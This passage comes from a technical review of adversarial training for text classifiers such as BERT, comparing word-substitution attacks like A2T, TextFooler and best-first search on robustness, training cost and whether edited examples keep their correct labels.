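| BERT after adversarial training | 12.7% | 20,000 (all) | 2,540 | 33 hours |

The second row is an upper bound for the last round, because that round attacks a model that still has one epoch of training left. The true times may differ considerably, because the 200-query limit shortens each attempt but makes more of them fail, and Yoo and Qi spread the work over several GPUs when they were available. Still, by this estimate, the attack takes most of a day per epoch on IMDB.

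A2T's strict constraints make it fail more often than TextFooler, which succeeded on 85.0% of IMDB reviews, so its speed advantage is smaller when measured per successful attack. Dividing each runtime by the expected number of successes gives about 14 seconds per adversarial example for A2T and 20 for TextFooler. By this estimate, A2T is about 1.5 times faster, compared with 2.9 times by raw runtime, though its examples stay closer to the original text.

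Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) found a similar balance of speed and strength in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, which compared A2T with BAE and their own genetic algorithm, GAversary, on short film reviews. They did not use any of the attacks for training.

| Attack on BERT (clean accuracy 84.2%) | Accuracy under attack | Queries per review | Total time |
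|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 18 | 400 seconds |
| BAE | 36.5% | 63 | 1,484 seconds |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 133 | 1,547 seconds |

GAversary needed about six times as many queries as A2T to attack a small convolutional network, but it took 66 seconds compared with A2T's 117. Unlike A2T, GAversary does not check parts of speech or sentence similarity. These checks probably take up most of A2T's time when the target model is small and each query is fast, so query counts alone can be a poor measure of how long an attack takes.

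### Robustness to A2T and clean accuracy

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, the short film reviews in MR, 30,000 sampled Yelp reviews and the sentence pairs in SNLI. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, then ran new A2T attacks on 1,000 test texts.

| Model and dataset | A2T success rate, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 42.9% → 12.7% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
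| BERT, MR | 20.9% → 13.2% | 85.4% → 85.6% |
| BERT, Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 96.3% → 96.7% |
| BERT, SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 90.3% → 90.2% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 34.3% → 12.4% | 95.3% → 95.6% |
| RoBERTa, MR | 18.6% → 12.1% | 87.5% → 88.0% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 19.9% → 7.6% | 97.3% → 97.5% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 48.4% → 8.3% | 91.6% → 91.2% |

These gains are much larger than those from the earlier retraining experiments with TextFooler, and clean accuracy barely fell. Calculated with the formula from the first section, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from about 54% to 82% on IMDB and from about 42% to 76% on SNLI.

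However, A2T is a weaker attack than TextFooler. It fooled the ordinary BERT model on fewer than half of the IMDB reviews, while TextFooler fooled it on 85%. The tests above also used the same attack as the training, and the gains against other attacks were mostly smaller.

The gains were smallest on MR. Yoo and Qi do not explain why, but the dataset has only 8,500 training reviews, so a full round adds just 1,700 adversarial examples, compared with 110,000 on SNLI. The reviews average about 20 words, and A2T is allowed to change two words in a review of that length. The attack's initial success rate was also 20.9%, barely enough to reach the 20% target in the first round.

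Clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in six cases and fell slightly in both SNLI cases. Yoo and Qi also tested each model on texts from a different source, for example running the IMDB model on Yelp reviews. Accuracy rose slightly in six of these eight cases. The largest change was a drop from 90.6% to 88.5% for BERT trained on MR and tested on Yelp.

To test whether the robustness came from the attack or just from more data, Yoo and Qi trained other models on about the same number of extra texts from two augmentation methods that don't attack the model. These were back-translation through German and SSMBA, which corrupts a text and has a language model reconstruct it. On IMDB, SSMBA lowered A2T's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 29.5%, nearly half of the improvement from adversarial training. On SNLI, it lowered the rate only from 53.3% to 51.0%. The benefit of attacking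 the model during training therefore varied a great deal between datasets.

Neither baseline perturbs embeddings, so the experiment cannot show whether a continuous method would have given similar robustness with less computation. The difference in computation may be large. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, report that training BERT with a multi-step embedding attack takes about two hours on a single GPU for one epoch of all 25,000 IMDB training reviews. They consider this slow and propose a faster version. The estimate for A2T's first round is more than seven times as long, not counting training on the examples, although the hardware may not be comparable.

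### Why more adversarial examples did not help

Yoo and Qi also varied the 20% target, training BERT on IMDB with values from 0 to 100%. The model trained with 20% was more robust to A2T than the others, and raising the target further did not steadily improve robustness. They concluded that developers can choose a low value and save time.

The stopping rule may explain part of this result. A2T succeeded on 42.9% of reviews before adversarial training, so the first round could not produce examples for much more than that share of the reviews, whatever the target. Later rounds, against a more robust model, would produce fewer. Targets of 60%, 80% and 100% would therefore give nearly the same training set. The experiment supports using a low target with A2T, but it gives little evidence of what would happen if an attack succeeded on every text.

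### Other cheap training attacks

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, took the use of gradients further. A2T uses the gradient to decide which word to change, then tests the substitutes one by one. Fast gradient projection uses it for both choices. It gives each candidate the score

(ŵ − w) · ∇L

where w is the embedding of the current word, ŵ is the embedding of the candidate, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to w. The product estimates how much the loss would rise if the candidate replaced the word. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). A candidate that differs from the current word by (0.2, −0.1) scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and one that differs by (−0.1, 0.3) scores 0. The attack makes the substitution with the highest score anywhere in the text, checks the label and computes a new gradient if it has to continue.

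The method is fast because it does not run the model on each candidate. Against an LSTM that sorts news items by topic, it generated 200 adversarial examples in 29 seconds. The next fastest attack in the comparison took 643 seconds, and PWWS took almost eight hours.

Wang and colleagues could therefore attack every training text with the current model. They also added a term to the loss that penalises differences between the model's outputs for a text and its attacked version. For a convolutional network on the same news dataset, accuracy under their attack rose from 37.5% to 78.0% with adversarial training alone and to 88.0% with the extra term. Clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.8%.

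Those results are far better than A2T's, but they come from 200 test items and older, smaller networks. Wang and colleagues did not test BERT, which matters because their method uses a single fixed vector for each word, while BERT splits some words into pieces and computes vectors that depend on context.

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) brought the same idea to BERT. Its Geometry Attack uses two gradients. The first gives the direction in which the whole text's vector should move to raise the loss, and the second, as in A2T, identifies the most influential word. BERT then proposes replacements for that word, and the attack discards those whose counter-fitted embeddings are too different from the original's. It computes the text's new vector for each remaining candidate, picks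 the candidate that moves the vector furthest in the desired direction, and repeats the process with another word.

The model must still run on every candidate, but a GPU can process many texts at once. The attack took 2.0 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 8.7 for TextFooler and 24.1 for BAE. At 2.0 seconds each, attacking all 25,000 training reviews once would take about 14 hours. Meng and colleagues had eight GPUs and generated new examples in every batch instead of once per epoch.

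The Geometry Attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.2% to 20.7% on news items and from 98.7% to 51.4% on IMDB. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points on either dataset. The attack is allowed to change up to 40% of the words in a text during training, so it starts from much higher success rates than A2T. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable.

The paper's main proposal is to add a stage of contrastive learning before this training. In this stage, the model learns, without labels, to give a text and its attacked version similar vectors. This lowered the two success rates further, to 18.7% and 48.7%, a small gain compared with what adversarial training had already achieved.

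Another way to save queries is to learn from past ones. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, fitted a simple statistical model to an attack's earlier successes and failures and used it to predict which words were worth changing. These predictions and a shortcut for choosing synonyms reduced TextFooler's greedy search from 1,134 queries per IMDB review to 404, with about the same success. They did not use the attack for training, where information from past queries would become less useful as the model being trained changed.

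A successor, GREATER, trains the attacker along with the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Iron Sharpens Iron* to train detectors of machine-generated text. Its attacker edits a machine-generated text until the detector classifies it as human-written. The attacker has no access to the detector's internals, so it takes gradients from a second, openly available model. A small network learns from those gradients and the detector's responses which words matter most. The attacker replaces those words in order of importance, using one query per replacement instead of one per candidate. Once the label flips, it undoes any changes that the attack did not need.

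Against a detector without adversarial training, this attack succeeded on 96.6% of texts with an average of 63 queries, while A2T succeeded on 45.5% with an average of 293 queries. After Li and colleagues trained the detector and the attacker together, updating both at every step, GREATER's own attack succeeded on 46.1%.

They also varied how many queries the attacker could make during training. Allowing more queries made the detector more robust to all seven attacks in that test. This result concerns the strength of each attack, whereas Yoo and Qi's concerns the number of examples. Stronger attacks need more computation, though, and even with this more efficient design, Li and colleagues list the computation needed for training among the method's main limitations.

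## Fresh attacks at every step, one-time attacks and random substitutions compared

Yoo and Qi attacked the model once per epoch, as a compromise between attacking it once before retraining and attacking it at every training step. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared those two extremes using the same tasks, models and attack space. They also tested adding randomly edited texts without running any attack, which most earlier experiments had left out.

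### One attack space for every method

Ivgi and Berant used BERT for two familiar tasks, the single sentences of SST-2 and the full-length reviews of IMDB. They used the larger RoBERTa model for the third, BoolQ, a set of 16,000 yes/no questions, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph. In BoolQ, they allowed edits only to the paragraph and protected any of its content words that also appeared in the question, because changing those could change the answer.

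All the methods took their substitutes from Alzantot and colleagues' synonym dictionary. Ivgi and Berant removed any substitute that changed the part of speech, made the text much less probable according to the language model GPT-2, or shifted the meaning of the surrounding words too far according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. An edited text could differ from the original in at most 10% of its words, rounded up. In a user study, people labelled the edited texts almost as accurately as the originals.

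When methods share an attack space, researchers can attribute differences in results to the search or the training method, but many comparisons lack a shared space. For example, the genetic attack of Singh and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy much further than A2T did, but it also changed 20.7% of the words, compared with A2T's 12.0%.

| Dataset | Words per text | Replaceable words | Synonyms for each | Versions without the 10% cap | Versions with the cap |
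|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 28 | about 6 |
| BoolQ | 97.7 | 38.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | about 10¹⁴ |
| IMDB | 242.4 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 × 10⁶⁴ | about 10³⁷ |

The fifth column gives Ivgi and Berant's own estimates, which are close to the formula (M + 1)^N and so appear to let every replaceable word change at once. The last column is a rough correction, calculated from the averages in the table:

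number of versions = the sum, for k from 1 to D, of C(N, k) × Mᵏ

Here N is the number of replaceable words, M the number of synonyms for each, D the largest number of changes allowed, and C(N, k) the number of ways to choose k words out of N. D is 25 for an average IMDB review, 10 for a BoolQ paragraph and 1 for a nine-word sentence.

Ivgi and Berant worked out the permitted substitutes for every text in advance, so GPT-2 and the sentence encoder did not have to run during training. All the methods, including random augmentation, depend on this preparation. An average IMDB review has about 350 permitted single-word substitutions.

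### How best-first search works

Ivgi and Berant used two attacks, TextFooler and a new one called BFF, for "best-first search over a factorized graph". In this graph, each point is a version of the text, and each link is the replacement of one word. A plain greedy search tries every synonym of every replaceable word before it makes a single change. On an average IMDB review, one step takes

97.3 × 3.6 ≈ 350 queries

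BFF splits the step in two ("factorizes" it), picking a position first and then a substitute for that position:

97.3 + 3.6 ≈ 101 queries

To score a position, it puts a randomly chosen synonym there and measures the model's confidence in the correct label. Within 1,000 queries, the plain search completes fewer than three steps and BFF completes nearly ten. The number of queries saved depends on the length of the text, and is only about one per step on SST-2.

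TextFooler ranks the positions once, at the start, whereas BFF rescores them after every change. Rescoring uses more queries but accounts for the words already replaced.

BFF can also return to a version it passed over earlier. It stores the versions it has scored, ordered by the model's confidence in the correct label, and always continues from the one with the lowest confidence. Suppose the best first change to a positive review lowers the confidence to 0.60 and the second-best lowers it to 0.65. A greedy search continues from the first version and fails if no further change brings the confidence below 0.5. In that case, BFF goes back to the second version, where one more change may lower the confidence to 0.40.

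TextFooler found many adversarial examples early on, but its success rate then levelled off, and BFF overtook it after a few hundred queries. With 2,000 queries per review, an ordinarily trained BERT was 70.2% accurate on IMDB under TextFooler and 49.9% accurate under BFF. When Ivgi and Berant removed BFF's ability to backtrack, its success rate fell, especially on BoolQ.

### The training methods

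Ivgi and Berant attacked every training text once for offline augmentation and half of every batch for online augmentation. An online batch of 48 IMDB reviews had 24 clean reviews and 24 that the attack had just edited to fool the current model. Each epoch included every text once clean and once attacked. Both methods had a budget of 1,000 queries per attack. If an online attack failed to change the label, the model trained on the version that had come closest, whereas A2T discards failed attempts.

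Random augmentation adds 1, 4, 8 or 12 randomly chosen versions of each text before training starts. Like the TextAttack library's augmentation recipes, it doesn't query the model. Ivgi and Berant also tested an online form, which draws 1,000 random versions of a text, runs the current model on all of them and trains on the hardest.

They trained each model for three epochs, then attacked 1,000 texts each from IMDB and BoolQ and 872 from SST-2, using both BFF and TextFooler with a budget of 2,000 queries. A text counted as correct only if both attacks failed. The accuracy figures are still upper limits, since a longer search could find more errors, particularly on IMDB.

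### Accuracy under attack and training time

Each cell gives accuracy under attack, followed by the training time as a multiple of ordinary training.

| Training method | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.5% (1×) | 41.2% (1×) | 50.0% (1×) |
| 1 random version | 83.5% (1.9×) | 50.3% (1.5×) | 52.2% (2.1×) |
| 4 random versions | 83.6% (3.8×) | 57.0% (4.5×) | 58.4% (5.1×) |
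| 8 random versions | 83.3% (5.4×) | 60.9% (8.0×) | 61.3% (9.3×) |
| 12 random versions | 84.2% (6.3×) | 60.1% (11.5×) | 63.0% (13.2×) |
| Offline TextFooler | 83.5% (3.0×) | 49.0% (56.1×) | 61.5% (8.6×) |
| Offline BFF | 84.6% (5.4×) | 54.3% (60.0×) | 62.3% (63.2×) |
| Online random | 84.9% (14.8×) | 68.5% (249.3×) | 66.0% (280.4×) |
| Online TextFooler | 84.0% (3.9×) | 67.4% (58.0×) | 65.3% (28.1×) |
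| Online BFF | 85.3% (21.1×) | 78.9% (270.7×) | 68.7% (215.9×) |

On IMDB, offline augmentation was a poor use of computing time. Training on eight random versions of each review gave more robustness than offline BFF in less than a seventh of the time. Online BFF gave far more robustness than either, but took 271 times as long as ordinary training.

In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022), four epochs of ordinary training on IMDB took 79 minutes on one type of GPU, so three epochs would take about an hour. At that rate, these multiples would amount to about 8 hours for training with eight random versions, two and a half days for offline BFF and 11 days for online BFF.

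None of the methods changed clean accuracy much. On IMDB it ranged from 93.4% with ordinary training to 94.2%. On SST-2 it fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, and on BoolQ it rose by one or two.

The clearest evidence for fresh attacks comes from TextFooler on IMDB. Online training made the model 18 points more robust than offline training did, and took almost the same time (58 times the baseline, compared with 56 for offline). This contradicts Si and colleagues, who got worse results when they generated new examples at every epoch.

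The near-equal training times for TextFooler on IMDB are unusual, though. Three epochs of online training involve three attacks on every text, so online training should take about three times as long as offline. On BoolQ, it took 3.3 times as long with TextFooler and 3.4 times with BFF. With BFF on IMDB, it took 4.5 times as long, perhaps because an attack on a more robust model uses more of its budget before it succeeds or stops. Ivgi and Berant do not explain why TextFooler on IMDB was different. Developers can probably expect online training to take several times as long as offline.

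Among the online methods, TextFooler offered the best trade-off between robustness and time on IMDB. Picking the hardest of 1,000 random versions gave about the same robustness but took more than four times as long. BFF added another 11.5 points of robustness but took nearly five times as long as TextFooler.

The pattern is weaker on the other two datasets. On SST-2, accuracy under attack was 80.5% even with ordinary training, because most sentences have few permitted versions. All the other methods scored between 83.3% and 85.3%. One percentage point is about nine sentences, and repeated runs typically varied by about half a point, so the ranking of the methods means little here.

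Fresh attacks still gave the best results on BoolQ, but the advantage of random augmentation over offline attacks is less clear. Ivgi and Berant say random augmentation trains about ten times faster, which is roughly right for IMDB. But on BoolQ, offline TextFooler matched eight random versions in both accuracy and training time. On SST-2, it matched four random versions and was slightly faster.

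Most of the IMDB results for offline and online attacks also come from single runs, because training took so long. Random augmentation had three runs, and its IMDB results had standard deviations of up to 2.1 points. The 25-point gap between online and offline BFF is much too large to be chance. The 6.6-point gap between eight random versions and offline BFF is probably too large as well, but the gap between eight and 12 random versions could be chance.

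FreeLB, a method that perturbs embeddings, reached 62.5% on IMDB in 1.8 times the baseline's training time, so random augmentation was not the fastest way to gain robustness there either.

### Why a few random versions help so much

Quantity is part of the explanation, since offline augmentation added one attacked version of each text while random augmentation added up to 12. With one added version per text, random augmentation reached 52.2% on BoolQ, compared with 61.5% for TextFooler and 62.3% for BFF. An attack example helped more than a random one on BoolQ, and random augmentation caught up by adding more examples. On IMDB, a single random version did about as well as a TextFooler example.

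Random versions of a text are quick enough to generate that many can be added. Adding eight versions of each text makes the training set nine times as large, and training on IMDB took eight times as long, so nearly all of the extra time was spent on training rather than on generating the versions.

Offline attacks also lose some of their advantage when the developer retrains the model, as Si and colleagues showed in their random-seed experiment. Random substitutions do not have this advantage because they do not target a particular model.

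A third likely reason is that the attack space has few synonyms per word. An average IMDB review has only about 350 permitted substitutions, and eight random versions with up to 25 changed words each can include as many as 200 of them. The same pairs of words recur in thousands of other reviews. The model can therefore see most of the common synonyms with the correct label, even though it sees almost none of the 10³⁷ possible combinations. Ivgi and Berant did not test this explanation, but it would fit the lack of improvement on IMDB from eight to 12 versions.

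However, an attacker can choose the most damaging combinations, which random sampling rarely produces. This may explain much of the 18-point gap on IMDB between eight random versions and online BFF.

### What happens in larger attack spaces

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) had already tried random augmentation with the same kind of synonyms, up to eight per word, but without capping the share of words the attacker could change. Adding four random versions of each IMDB review raised a convolutional network's accuracy under a genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%.

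Their own method, certified training, reached 75.0%. It calculates an upper limit on the loss over every permitted combination of substitutions, then trains the model to lower that limit. One epoch took two to four times as long as an ordinary one, and clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Jia and colleagues also varied the number of random versions from 1 to 64, but random augmentation never came close to the robustness of certified training. (Ivgi and Berant did not include certified training because the limits become too loose to be useful in models like BERT.)

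Jia and colleagues found that after certified training, the attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed altogether, whereas after random augmentation it could still succeed by changing many words at once. In one review, the attack changed 15 words to fool the ordinary model, including turning "looked very cheesy" into "seemed supremely dorky". Random sampling cannot cover the enormous number of possible combinations of that many substitutions.

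The results were much closer on the short sentences of SNLI. For one of the two models, random augmentation raised accuracy under attack from 40.3% to 70.8%, compared with 73.7% for certified training. Random sampling therefore works best when texts are short or a cap limits the number of changes.

The cap has a large effect on the attacks too. *TextGrad* (2022) gives TextFooler's success rate against an ordinarily trained BERT on SST-2 for different caps:

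| Share of words the attack may change | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's success rate | 14.6% | 42.7% | 62.8% | 75.4% | 82.8% | 86.7% |

At 25%, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 16.0%. Ivgi and Berant's figure of 80.5% for ordinary training on the same dataset therefore depends heavily on their 10% cap and strict filters. Their ranking of the training methods might not hold for a less restricted attacker.

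Training on random examples can be much less useful than training on targeted ones, even in a very small attack space. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) uses spaces small enough to check every version of a text, so the results do not depend on how well an attack searches. It compares training on a random version with training on one found by HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to estimate which edit will raise the loss most.

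In one test, the attacker could make up to two swaps of neighbouring letters and two keyboard slips near the start of a news item. After ordinary training, the model correctly classified every version the attacker could produce for 60.1% of items. This share was 68.2% after random augmentation and 84.9% after training with HotFlip. Across nine combinations of dataset, model and edits, random augmentation raised the share by 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and HotFlip raised it by 3.9 to 24.8.

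These gains from random substitutions are similar to the 2 to 9 points that Ivgi and Berant gained from a single random version of each text. This suggests that their larger gains came from using many versions of each text, not only from the small attack space.

### Later comparisons and cheaper online attacks

The closest later comparison is by Altinisik and colleagues. They trained BERT with three attacks that generate new examples during training, and with two methods that add edited texts once, without an attack. They then tested each model against TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. The table shows their results for IMDB.

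| Training method | Average success rate of the four attacks | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.8% | 79.0 |
| SSMBA, added once | 61.0% | 112.8 |
| Back-translation, added once | 41.6% | 210.5 |
| A2T | 59.5% | 1,600.5 |
| A2T with BERT's substitutes | 49.2% | 1,494.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 1,495.2 |

Back-translation gave the most robust model in about an eighth of A2T's time. Altinisik and colleagues think it did well because long reviews produce good and varied translations. On the short film reviews in MR, its average was 56.5%, almost the same as the 56.1% for A2T and BERT-Attack.

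They nevertheless conclude that training on attacks gives better robustness than adding texts once, which their IMDB averages do not support. The results agree with Ivgi and Berant's finding that edits made without an attack, which take little compute, can compete with examples found by a search. However, back-translation rephrases whole sentences instead of swapping words at random, and A2T is a weaker attack than online BFF and is run less often. The comparison therefore leaves open whether back-translation could compete with a strong attack run at every step.

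*TextGrad* can run stronger online attacks in few steps. It gives every word a probability of being replaced and every candidate substitute a probability of being chosen. It then samples edited texts from these probabilities, averages their gradients and shifts the probabilities towards more damaging edits. Five rounds were enough to beat the other attacks in the paper's comparison, so training used five rounds per attack.

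On SST-2, this training raised BERT's accuracy under the TextGrad attack from 6.0% to 50.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.1% to 80.4%. In the same experiment, training on TextFooler examples lowered clean accuracy to 88.2%. Ivgi and Berant, who used a narrower attack space, saw no such loss. TextGrad can change up to 25% of the words and takes its substitutes from a language model's predictions, so more of its training examples may have the wrong label.

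The choice of loss also matters. TRADES, a method from image recognition, trains a model to give similar outputs for clean and attacked inputs. Using it with the TextGrad attack raised accuracy under that attack further, to 55.9%. But when Wang and colleagues used TRADES with their fast gradient projection attack, a convolutional network's accuracy on news items under PWWS was only 33.5%, compared with 77.0% for plain adversarial training and 88.0% with their own extra loss term.

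Wang and colleagues' method remains a standard baseline. *S-GBT* (2026), which proposes a new form of certified training, compares against it and one other adversarial training method. The computation that attacks require still limits such experiments. For this reason, *S-GBT* reports results on 1,000 test texts per dataset, even though its models are small convolutional and recurrent networks.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) tries to reduce the number of queries a greedy attack uses to rank words. The reduction should be greatest on long texts, where Ivgi and Berant's online training was slowest.

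Developers might also be able to reuse attacks across epochs. Yang and colleagues found that the embedding perturbations for a given text are similar in successive epochs, so one version of their method computes them only every few epochs and reuses them in between. If the words that fool a model also stay similar between epochs, online discrete training could save time in the same way.

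## Generated examples whose label is no longer true

All of these training methods copy the original text's label onto the edited text, which is safe only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. When Ivgi and Berant tried TextFooler's original attack space on SST-2, the attack replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a positive review, producing "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study". A model that labels this sentence negative is right, but the attack counts that prediction as a success, and a developer who uses the sentence for training gives it a positive label.

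### How a wrong label affects training

A classifier's loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the supplied label. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 5% for the "unconvincing" review, the loss is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, compared with about 0.05 for a text whose supplied label gets 95%. The mislabelled review therefore strongly influences the next update, and the model can lower the loss by giving less weight to "unconvincing".

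Attacks also concentrate such errors, because they keep the edits that change the model's prediction. Suppose that 5 of 100 edited reviews have truly changed sentiment, and that the model classifies 90% of both the changed and the unchanged reviews correctly. On average, its prediction changes correctly for 4.5 of the 5 and wrongly for 9.5 of the other 95. The attack returns all 14 with their original labels, so about a third of its examples are mislabeled, compared with 5% under random augmentation. If the model is 98% accurate, the attack's share rises to 72%.

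*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tests whether training on synonyms makes a model ignore words that matter. The paper's antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite, so that the correct label should change, and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. BERT classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of a similar question, and still did so with 97.6% confidence after the attack replaced "difference" with "sameness".

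The table gives attack success rates on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. SAFER trains on random synonym substitutions without running an attack.

| Training method | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
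| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much more robust to synonyms but also more likely to miss an antonym. A2T, which changes at most 10% of the words, had almost no effect on the antonym results. On Quora question pairs, it even lowered the antonym attack's success against BERT from 44.9% to 36.3%. Chen and colleagues did not count the wrong labels in the training data, so synonym training may cause some of the insensitivity to antonyms even when every label is correct. Their own method trains the model to give a text and its synonym version similar vectors, and to move the antonym version's vector away. This greatly reduced the antonym attack's success but gave less robustness to synonyms than SAFER or A2T.

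### What the filters miss

A part-of-speech check rejects "similar" as a substitute for the verb "like". It rarely rejects opposites, because they usually share a part of speech, as "compelling" and "unconvincing" do.

Embedding distance compares two words without the sentence around them. Counter-fitting pushes most antonyms apart, but evidently not all of them. Words with several senses also cause problems. Chen and colleagues give the example of "race", which is a synonym of "competition", but not in "the whole race of human kind".

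Sentence encoders take context into account, but changing one word may barely move the vector of a long text. Ivgi and Berant compared only the 15 words around each edit, which should reduce this problem. Even a high similarity threshold doesn't guarantee that a substitution preserves the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 7 whether single substitutions preserved the meaning. BAE's substitutions averaged 1.85 and BERT-Attack's averaged 2.55, even though BAE requires a sentence similarity of 0.936 and BERT-Attack only 0.2.

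Similarity filters are still useful. Hauser and colleagues found that substitutions with higher word or sentence similarity were more likely to preserve meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), which tests the filters themselves for errors, reports that the Universal Sentence Encoder is effective, while BERTScore, another similarity measure, is "nearly ineffectual".

The last common filter is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Ivgi and Berant rejected substitutes that raised GPT-2's perplexity by more than 25%. This removes garbled sentences, but it can miss substitutions that change the label, because "the food was bad" is about as predictable as "the food was good".

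### Human judgements and stricter thresholds

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked crowdworkers to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning. They avoided asking whether the texts were "similar", because people tend to say yes when most of the words match. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers required. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's.

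They then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but adds a grammar checker and stricter thresholds. It raises the minimum word similarity from 0.5, in the version of TextFooler they tested, to 0.9, and sets the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, measured with a BERT-based encoder. They chose both values based on further surveys.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler → TFAdjusted | Success rate against BERT, TextFooler → TFAdjusted |
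|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The word-similarity threshold accounts for most of the fall in success rate. Removing it raised TFAdjusted's success rate on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, while removing the sentence-similarity threshold raised it to 45.0% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%. At a word-similarity threshold of 0.9, the average word has fewer than one permitted substitute, so the attack often has none to try.

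Morris and colleagues also trained BERT on examples made from the same 9,595 short film reviews. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, which slightly lowered clean accuracy, and TFAdjusted produced 825, which slightly raised it. Neither set significantly changed robustness on average over five random seeds. The stricter TFAdjusted set was a ninth of the size, so any difference between the results could be due to the quality of the examples or their number.

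Hauser and colleagues object that such strict thresholds also discard substitutions that people accept. But their own estimate of attack quality is even harsher. They count an attack as valid only if every substitution in it scores at least 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree"):

share of valid attacks ≈ the sum, over i, of p(i) × vⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and v is the share of substitutions that are acceptable. For TextFooler, v is about 0.24, so about 24% of its one-word attacks would be valid, 6% of its two-word attacks and 1.4% of its three-word attacks. The paper concludes that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent, which they are not.

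For training, though, the label matters more than the exact meaning, and it can stay correct after a swap such as "cheese" for "pie". In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people label film and service reviews as positive or negative. The participants correctly labeled 88.8% of the unedited texts and 71.9% of the adversarial ones. For four attacks, these results can be compared with the ratings of single substitutions.

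| Attack | Adversarial texts that people labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Substitutions rated above 5 out of 7 (Hauser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 24% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 7% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 3% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, but the attacks preserve a text's label far more often than its meaning. Labelling accuracy on TextFooler's texts was not significantly different from accuracy on unedited texts, so the "unconvincing" review is not typical of its output. Accuracy on BAE's texts was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

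People also find valid substitutions hard to write. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people edit texts to fool a sentiment classifier. Independent annotators found that only 58% of the successful edits kept the original sentiment.

### Checking a restricted attack space

Ivgi and Berant tested their filters with 25 graduate students in natural language processing. They sampled 100 texts each from SST-2 and BoolQ and 50 from IMDB, then made one random version and one BFF version of each text. Two students labelled each version, and no student saw more than one version of the same text.

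| Dataset | Original texts | Random edits | BFF edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

Accuracy on random edits stayed close to accuracy on the originals. It was lower on BFF's edits in all three datasets, as expected if searching for errors also turns up wrong labels. This difference may be another reason random augmentation competes so well with offline attacks, although the samples are small. Accuracy on BoolQ rose 2.5 points with random edits, which cannot really make the task easier, so the rise gives a rough idea of the noise.

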